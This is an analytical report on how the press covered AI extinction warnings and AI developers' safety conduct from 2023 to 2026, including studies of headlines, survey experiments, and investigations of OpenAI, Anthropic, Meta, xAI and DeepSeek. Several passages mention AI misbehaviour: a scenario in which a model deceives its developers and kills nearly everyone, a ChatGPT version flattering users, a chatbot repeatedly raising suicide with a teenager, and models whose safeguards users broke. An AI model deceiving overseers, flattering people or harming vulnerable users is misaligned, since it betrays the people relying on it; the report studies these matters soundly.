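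The newspapers' political leanings did not explain much of the difference between them. The danger theme made up 47% of the headlines in the right-leaning Times, 29% in the right-leaning Daily Mail and 32% in the left-leaning Guardian. Some newspapers had few headlines (the Mail had only about 30), and Roe and Perkins report no score for how well two coders agreed.

They call some of the danger headlines sensational, arguing that sudden and imminent destruction of the world is not an accurate assessment of the risk. That seems a little unfair to the headline writers, at least when they were quoting someone, as with "annihilation", which was Musk's own word. The better complaint is that a headline has room for the word and the name but not for a reason, so people who read only the headline have to decide whether to trust Musk without knowing his argument.

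### Hype, or inevitability

Critics had long accused journalists of hyping AI, and the extinction warnings fitted that accusation because they made the technology sound impressive. João Magalhães and Rik Smit think hype is too simple a description. They examined coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. All three newspapers expressed fascination with systems like ChatGPT but also reported conflict among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Their coverage assumed that AI would inevitably transform society in ways nobody could predict, and repeatedly compared it with nuclear weapons and climate change.

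Magalhães and Smit describe this as a drama in which journalists also take part. Kevin Roose of The New York Times had taken part directly in February 2023, when he published his own long conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, which told him it wanted to be alive.

Magalhães argues that newspapers served the interests of the large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more room to people who call for radical resistance. He is arguing for a cause, and an interpretive study of three newspapers cannot show what readers took from them. But his point applies to the pause letter, whose signatories claimed that people could stop developing more powerful AI, at least for six months. A newspaper that assumes more powerful AI will arrive anyway will tend to treat such a demand as a gesture, and to ask who made it instead of whether it could work. The comparison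 with nuclear weapons could have challenged that assumption, because governments have restricted those weapons by treaty.

### How much of the coverage was about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) places the warnings in the context of wider news coverage of AI. The researchers searched a large news archive for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and obtained the full text of 42,853, from 27 countries. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to summarise any negative effects of AI described in each article, and it found some in 16,312. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by type of risk, and the model sorted the rest. The team analysed only the six of twelve broad categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases that people had found.

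| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs and the economy, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance, loss of human creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse images, hate speech, weapons instructions) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

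Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories, appearing in about 1,180 articles, or 7.2% of those that mentioned some harm. That is less than 3% of all 42,853 articles, and even that may be too high. In the test against the human coders, GPT-4o found 36 of the 38 existential summaries but also put about a dozen others in the category. The published instructions to the model define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI. This looks like a copying mistake, though GPT-4o evidently relied more on the category's name than on the definition.

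The percentage is more informative than the rank, because the rank depends on how the researchers grouped the categories. "Societal" covers everything from unemployment to fake election news. In the hand-sorted sample, which used 30 narrower types of risk, existential risk came up 38 times and discrimination 37. The gap was wider in the full collection, which the model sorted, with 13% of articles dealing with discrimination. By either count, extinction was a minor but regular subject. It did not dominate the news about AI, although some critics of the extinction warnings, and perhaps some advocates, imagined that it did.

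Mentions of existential risk varied modestly by region. It appeared in 9.0% of the articles from Europe and the Middle East, in 6.7% of those from North America, and least often in those from Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. In Australia and New Zealand the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1%, but they published so few of the articles that a handful of stories could have produced it.

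The same team looked more closely at politics in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They sorted 12,385 articles mentioning a harm, from six countries, into seven categories devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Extinction falls under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that also includes chatbots that work badly. That category appeared in 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones, the highest share of the six countries. In the United States it ranked fourth of the seven, just behind discrimination.

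In this category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards people could easily break, while right-leaning ones wrote about machines that might annihilate humankind or take control of civilisation. Allaham and colleagues chose these as examples, so they don't show how common each theme was, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. Still, the examples fit the percentages in the first paper. Studies of earlier coverage had found liberal outlets warier of AI in general, so the political pattern depends on the danger in question. Right-leaning outlets were also the most likely to report discrimination by AI, often against conservatives.

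Both papers draw on the same archive and period, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both also leave out most paywalled articles, where many of the long explanations appeared.

### The charge of distraction

Mitchell's complaint about the pause letter soon became the standard objection to all such warnings. Critics argue that public attention to the dangers of AI is limited, and that talk of a spectacular catastrophe that may never come draws it away from the bias, fraud and surveillance already hurting people. Some add that this suits the developers, because warnings of extinction make their products sound powerful and encourage governments to regulate future systems rather than those already on sale.

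Before ChatGPT's release, an interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories about superintelligence, which make it easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature made a similar criticism under a headline telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. A week later The Washington Post described extinction as "a purely hypothetical risk" in an article about how students at Stanford and other elite universities had become preoccupied with it. *Big bang, low bar* discusses both pieces and disagrees with Nature's. Its central principle is that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A purely hypothetical risk can therefore still deserve attention, as the risk of nuclear war did before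 anyone had fought one.

People with very different interests made the same charge. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, both prominent critics of the AI industry, made it in Scientific American. The Guardian reported in October 2023 that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had made it too. A House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe. Because Gomez runs an AI company, the charge is harder to treat as a dispute between campaigners and companies. Dismissing the fear of extinction may help some firms by keeping regulation light, even if the fear helps others by making AI look powerful.

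For two years hardly anyone on either side offered evidence. The charge is that more worry about one thing causes less worry about another, and researchers can test at least part of that claim.

### Three experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people recruited online. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, the first and third in the United States and the second in both the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards.

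Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with an opening sentence or two, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and the control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ in subject and not in tone or politics. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. Only the third experiment included all three questions.

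As expected, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI's capability of causing existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. If extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, as critics charge, the same readers should have cared less about those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
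|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they ran many tests, and some will look impressive by chance. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect. Six of the seven estimates are positive, but only one has a p-value clearly below 0.05, and it shows that extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms.

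The exception is the −0.42 in the second study, where people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact. The result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. Anyone who believes the distraction charge could fairly cite it, but the third study used the same question with a larger sample and found a small difference in the opposite direction, so the earlier result was probably chance.

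Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Oddly, they rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, although existential risks could kill everyone. Perhaps the scale left little room to rate extinction higher, since a serious harm already scores eight or nine out of ten. Or participants may not have pictured the end of humanity at all, even after reading five headlines about it.

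*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the result and generalised from it, arguing that one should doubt most claims that concern about one problem drives out concern about another. It also objected to Hoes's announcement of the paper, in which she described existential risk as "sci-fi doom". The phrase suggests that she was not a supporter of the extinction warnings, which makes her finding in their favour a bit more convincing.

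The paper's title overstates the evidence, though. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, while the public read such headlines for months, and nobody measured the effect of that longer exposure. Hoes was more careful in comments published by the University of Zurich, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

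A rating scale also lets someone give both dangers nine out of ten without choosing between them. But an editor with only one reporter to assign has to choose between two stories, and a parliamentary committee with six hearings has to choose its subjects. The strongest version of the charge is about those choices, so no survey of the public can test it.

The evidence is mixed on whether extinction warnings diverted lawmakers from present harms. The British government focused its AI summit of November 2023 on the most capable models, and more than a hundred organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that it had shut out the workers and communities already affected. A month later, European Union negotiators agreed on an AI law with long sections on hiring, policing and credit scoring. As for editors, Allaham and colleagues found about seven articles on societal risks for every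 one on existential risk. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings largely displaced coverage of other risks, although nobody can know what it would have been without them. When critics revived the charge in 2026, the part about editors was still untested.

### A scenario, a book and a ban

The warnings of 2025 gave journalists much more material. In April a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that take over and speed up its research. The company's safety staff find signs that a model is deceiving them, and its leaders must choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. In one of the story's two endings, they race on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other,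 they slow down and keep control, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

Reporters could hardly describe *AI 2027* without explaining how the events it forecast would come about. In The New York Times, Roose went through the main steps and quoted Ali Farhadi, the head of an AI research institute in Seattle, who said the forecast lacked grounding in scientific evidence. Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo at length for the same newspaper. The New Yorker compared the scenario with the work of two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Readers could see that the two views differed mainly over whether AI can speed up AI research as much as Kokotajlo's group supposed.

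The story format also had drawbacks. A vivid story can seem more probable than it is, because its ending depends on every step coming true. Critics could easily attack the year in the title, although some of the group already thought a later date more likely. Because OpenBrain is fictional, reporters could discuss its choices in detail without asking OpenAI, Google or Anthropic what they would do if their own staff caught a model lying.

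Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. They compare training to evolution to explain how an AI system could end up with goals that nobody chose. Evolution shaped humans to seek out sugar for its energy, but humans went on to invent sweeteners that have none. Like Bostrom, they expect a much smarter system with the wrong goals to take the resources people need, and they add that there would be no second attempt. They want an international treaty to halt the work, with limits on the most powerful computer chips.

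Book reviewers are among the few newspaper writers whose job is to summarise arguments. The Guardian's reviewer explained Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and took it seriously. The New York Times printed a scornful review that spent much of its space on the writing, as well as a profile of Yudkowsky under a headline about a prophet of doom. New Scientist's reviewer responded to the argument and rejected it. Someone who read all of these would have learned what Yudkowsky and Soares thought and at least some of the reasons for doubting it, which the reports on the one-sentence statement two years earlier did not explain. But people who don't read book reviews would have missed most of this coverage.

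In October the Future of Life Institute again gathered signatures for a public statement. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, and headlines in The Guardian and from the Associated Press named the couple first.

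People who agree on almost nothing else signed the call for a ban, which might matter to a politician wondering whether one could ever pass. It was more revealing that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign a text that would have stopped their own work. All three had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which committed them to nothing.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Two of them work for a foundation that wants to engage the public, so they have a practical interest in what works. If they are right,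 extinction warnings have trouble holding people's attention, contrary to the charge that such warnings are a distraction.

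## Reporting on the developers' conduct, November 2023 to June 2026

Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Less than six months later, OpenAI's board fired him, and newspapers that had mostly covered what AI companies sold or predicted became interested in what went on inside one of them. Most of the best-known investigations of the following years were about OpenAI, because it was the most famous developer, it had made unusually specific promises, and many of the people who left were willing to talk.

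### Why the board fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. A nonprofit with a duty to humanity still controlled OpenAI, so many people assumed the directors had responded to some danger. The next day OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with safety or financial wrongdoing. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

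Reporters had only unnamed sources to fill the gap. The New York Times reported that Altman had tried to push out a director, Helen Toner, over an academic paper in which she compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery known as Q*. The Q* story spread widely, although Reuters had not seen the letter and The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received one.

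In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's removal. The lawyers blamed the removal on a breakdown of trust, ruled out product safety as the cause and said Altman's conduct had not required it. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders could not check the reasoning.

Toner gave the first detailed on-the-record account in May 2024, six months after the firing. She said on a podcast that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who now chaired the board, replied by citing the lawyers' findings.

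Documents took even longer to emerge. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, and his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and former chief scientist who had voted to fire Altman. The transcript became public in November 2025. Sutskever had sent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. But he testified that most of its screenshots came from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people involved.

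Two years of reporting neither fully confirmed the safety explanation nor ruled it out. The directors had not discovered a dangerous system, although the Q* story suggested they had. But if Toner is right, they could not rely on what the chief executive told them about safety, so they would have had trouble recognising a dangerous system if there were one.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, as did Jan Leike, who had led its long-term safety team with him. Departing staff said unusually little about their reasons. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported an explanation in Vox. People leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars.

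Piper had seen the agreement herself, so her story had stronger evidence than most reporting about OpenAI, which depended on what people remembered. Altman replied within a day or so. In posts quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it.

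The first part of that reply could be true and still be a weak defence, since a threat that silences everyone never has to be carried out. Piper checked the second part against more documents, and days later she reported that Altman's signature was on papers that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. The signature does not prove that he read the clause, but it meant that reporters could no longer simply repeat his claim that he did not know about it.

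OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity and to release former employees from agreements that bound only them. Bloomberg confirmed this, but *OpenAI Fallout* points out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee got the message, and that people still under an agreement could not say so. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee described how OpenAI had released him from his promise not to criticise it but still barred him from mentioning that the promise had existed. He had to write to the personnel department for permission to say he had been released.

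Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. This became public in mid-2024 on LessWrong, an online forum, where Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed it and said that the people concerned were free to speak. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, now rules out agreements with clauses that stop staff from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that such clauses exist.

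### One fifth of the computers

Sutskever and Leike had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. AI research needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, so computing power was scarce, and the rest of the company wanted it too.

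Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never got anything close to that share. He spoke to half a dozen unnamed sources who knew the team's work. Some feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing their equity under the agreements that Piper had revealed that week. They told him that managers had repeatedly rejected the team's requests for extra chips, and they named the executive who delivered the refusals. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

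One part of the story is backed by a public statement from Leike, who had posted after resigning that his team was "sometimes" struggling for computing power. The sources disagreed about when this began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, but another said it had been a problem from the start. Kahn reported the disagreement, which makes the rest of the story easier to trust.

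He also reported a weakness in his own case. According to one source, OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. Under the last and most generous reading, OpenAI could have given the team little for three years without breaking its promise, but that reading became hard to defend when it disbanded the team of about 25 people after less than a year.

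When five US senators asked about the promise of computing power that summer, OpenAI answered that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the whole firm, not one team. But the original announcement had promised the computing power to "this effort" directly after introducing Superalignment. A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI did not publish its own figures, which could have settled the matter.

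The team's end was part of a wider series of departures. Fortune (2024) listed eight more in August, including the co-founder John Schulman, and Fortune (2024) reported in October that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months. People also leave for better offers, and some of them went to do similar work elsewhere, including Schulman and Leike, who went to Anthropic. The departures alone therefore don't show that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety.

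### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public about AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. Several of the current employees signed anonymously. The signatories asked developers to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach regulators, and to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

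The New York Times described OpenAI insiders blowing the whistle on "a culture of recklessness and secrecy", as quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that they called the company reckless but offered few details. The signatories had explained in their letter that they could not give details without breaking the agreements they were complaining about. Both points are fair, but they leave readers with very little evidence for judging the accusation.

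Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, gave the Times one detail that a reporter could check. He said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, then looked again and confirmed that it had used the model in a small test that the board had not reviewed beforehand. The episode was minor, and nobody seems to have been hurt, but it is a clear example of a developer's partner breaking a safety rule and having to retract its denial. It received much less attention than the word "reckless".

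OpenAI said it was proud of its record and that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. California's law on advanced AI, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. NBC reported that autumn that OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofit critics, whom the law does not cover.

### Tests against the clock

OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, in a story the Sun Journal also carried, that staff had squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The Post cited three unnamed people. One said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

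The Post's best evidence came from a representative of the OpenAI team that ran the tests, also unnamed. He said that a week had been enough to complete them but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. He also described preparations that the critics had left out. His team had rehearsed for weeks, hired people in several cities, and agreed with managers that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version it had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future.

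The employees who complained about the shortage of time had expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI's published results, which came out three months after the launch, put it within the limits for release. The worry was that a company that hurries a test it expects to pass may also hurry the next one, when the result is less certain. Fortune later gave the testing time as nine days, which hardly changes the point but shows how much even a simple number can vary when it comes from anonymous sources.

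In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to examine new models, compared with six months for some testers of GPT-4. One of those testers said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported concern that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

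OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it balanced speed and care well. That could be right, because a computer can do in an afternoon what once took a team a month. The number of days is a poor measure of how good a test is, and reporters relied on it mainly because they could not see the tests. But within a week, the outside tester METR gave the reporting some on-the-record support, noting in its published evaluation of OpenAI's next model, o3, that it had done the work in a relatively short time.

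OpenAI also rewrote its safety framework that month, adding that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had a similar clause, which most readers heard about only in 2026, if at all.

### What the lawsuits showed

Reporters who investigated the deaths of chatbot users had the users' conversations to work from, while reporters covering safety tests had no such record. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI after his death. The New York Times reported both cases at length. After each death, the family had found the teenager's long exchanges with a chatbot.

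The Raines' complaint drew on chat logs to allege that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. It said OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody had stepped in. The family's lawyers also used a Post report from a year earlier, which cited three unnamed people. They alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, into a week, an allegation the company would now have to answer in court.

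The complaint gave only the family's side. OpenAI expressed sympathy but said the family had quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The press could not fully weigh the two versions while the transcripts were sealed. OpenAI had, however, already conceded publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

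These cases led companies to change their products faster than any warning about extinction has. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's. A settlement ends a case without a trial and usually keeps the companies' internal papers private.

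For a November 2025 report, the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found nearly 50 cases of people who had had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. It reported that OpenAI had released an overly flattering version of the model because people in trials came back to it more often, although staff who judged the model's behaviour had felt that something was off. OpenAI withdrew that version within days.

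This reporting covers a present harm, which is what some critics think the press should concentrate on. It also has some bearing on the fear of losing control of AI. OpenAI rewarded a model for pleasing people and got behaviour that nobody there wanted, which is a small version of the problem the Superalignment team was set up to solve. Still, a flattering chatbot is very different from one that resists its makers, and OpenAI had no trouble switching this one off.

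### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

In the spring of 2025, reporters used public information, not leaks, to check whether Google had kept its promises. Google had pledged to publish safety information when it released powerful models, but Fortune and TechCrunch reported that it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March without a system card. Google said the release was experimental. It published a short document about three weeks after the release and a longer one later. In August, TIME reported that 60 British members of parliament had accused Google of breaking its pledge, which the company denied.

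The strongest investigation of Meta was about how its chatbots could talk to children. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages that allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Staff including the company's chief ethicist had approved the rulebook. Meta confirmed that the document was real, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The evidence in this investigation is at least as good as in anything published on OpenAI in the same years. The investigation does not cover what Meta would do if a model became hard to control.

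xAI's problems were often visible to anyone with an account on X. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network, and days later the company released a new model without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI by name, which is rare among competitors, though they have an interest in a rival's embarrassment. Early in 2026 users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries opened inquiries. In February 2026 an unnamed former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk has said that safety there is everyone's job. That may be a sensible way to run a company or an excuse for not having a safety team, and one former employee's account is not enough to tell which.

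Coverage of the Chinese developers has depended more on outside testers. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, the security company Wiz found one of its databases, which contained users' chats, exposed on the internet. Researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on its R1 model, and it refused none. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a reporter can commission such tests without permission, which is harder to do with OpenAI's or Anthropic's best systems. But reporters can learn little about decisions inside the company from testing its product. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese firms that signed safety commitments in December 2024, and reporters could compare the firms' conduct with those commitments. Finding a source is harder, because the Chinese state controls the press and employees who talk to a foreign newspaper risk much more than losing their shares.

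### The resignations of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted a letter that included the line "the world is in peril". *One week in AI safety* (2026) recounts that he planned to move to Britain and write poetry. These details made good headlines, but Sharma attributed the danger to a whole series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Savine, in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, singles out that sentence as the one that mattered. Sharma gave no example, so it could be an accusation against Anthropic or a remark about human nature.

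Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, was much more precise. She objected in The New York Times to the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, because people had told it about their illnesses and beliefs and advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit that. A reporter can follow up on such a claim by asking what data the advertisers will get. Two co-founders of xAI also announced their departures, so half of the original 12 had gone.

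Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, told Scripps News viewers that researchers who build safety guardrails had publicly walked away from the world's most powerful AI companies. Grouping the departures makes them look like a single alarm, although one person had written about his values, another had written about advertising, and the xAI founders had not presented their exits as a protest over safety. The number of departures is a reason to investigate, but it is not a substitute for asking each person why they left.

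### A pledge to pause, and who read the small print

Fifteen days after Sharma's letter, Anthropic replaced its safety framework. Anyone could download the old and new versions and compare them, so reporters did not need a leak or a brave employee to cover the change. Their coverage is therefore a good test of how closely they read the documents.

In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic said it would temporarily pause training more powerful models if they advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. It later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. From 24 February 2026, whether Anthropic would delay depended mostly on its competitors.

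| Situation | Until 24 February 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Pause until the safeguards are adequate | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are adequate | Delay until Anthropic's are at least as good |
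| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or close behind | Pause, but a footnote let Anthropic lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |

In the new policy, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR later found that development at Anthropic had very roughly doubled in speed, which is close to that threshold, though METR may have measured progress differently.

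*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, calls the footnote an "escape clause". The 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened it to cover any competitor about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then relax its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act. Savine was wrong to conclude that the industry's last unconditional safety brake had gone, because the brake had conditions from the start.

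TIME reported the change the day it happened, with an interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME explained the old pledge and also reported that Anthropic would still delay if it was leading the race and thought the danger was significant. The Wall Street Journal reported the change at about the same time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* summarised the story the next day, relying on TIME for Kaplan's reasons.

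CNN's account, which CP24 published as *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), also came out within a day. It described the old rule correctly but left out the circumstances in which Anthropic still promised to delay. It also called the whole framework nonbinding. Anthropic had used similar words about its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a new list of goals, but the framework still contains firm promises, such as keeping the existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. Neither CNN nor TIME mentioned the footnote.

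Other outlets made different mistakes. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the original pause rule word for word but got the name of the new roadmap wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* clearly explained the new position, that Anthropic would not stop work on a dangerous model if a rival had already released one as good. But it also said that outsiders would review the company's new risk reports. Anthropic guarantees this only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has redacted a significant part of it, and no model yet met that description.

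On the same Tuesday, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to let the military use its models more freely or lose a $200 million contract. News outlets differed on whether to link this ultimatum to the change in Anthropic's safety policy. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the change "in the wake of" the Pentagon's pressure. CNN mentioned both events but wrote that it was not clear whether they were connected. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy* reported that Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal there was no connection.

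Anthropic's denial is plausible. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what customers may do with Claude, such as watching Americans or running weapons, and the company sets those limits in a separate document from the new framework. Anthropic also published a roadmap and a long risk report along with the framework, which must have taken more than a few days to write. None of this explains why it chose that week. The effect on coverage is clearer. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, a newsletter about the rewrite, noted that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon had dominated the week's headlines.

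In the most worrying passage of its explanation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not prove that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had been inconclusive. Anthropic was admitting that it could not tell whether its models were dangerous in one of the ways it feared most. CNN quoted from the same post and reported on the competition and the politics, but did not mention this admission.

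Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first, mainly because they thought it made the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely. After closer study they came to see it more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they argue that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could mean stopping. But they understand why people felt misled, since Anthropic had let the public believe that the pledge was firm.

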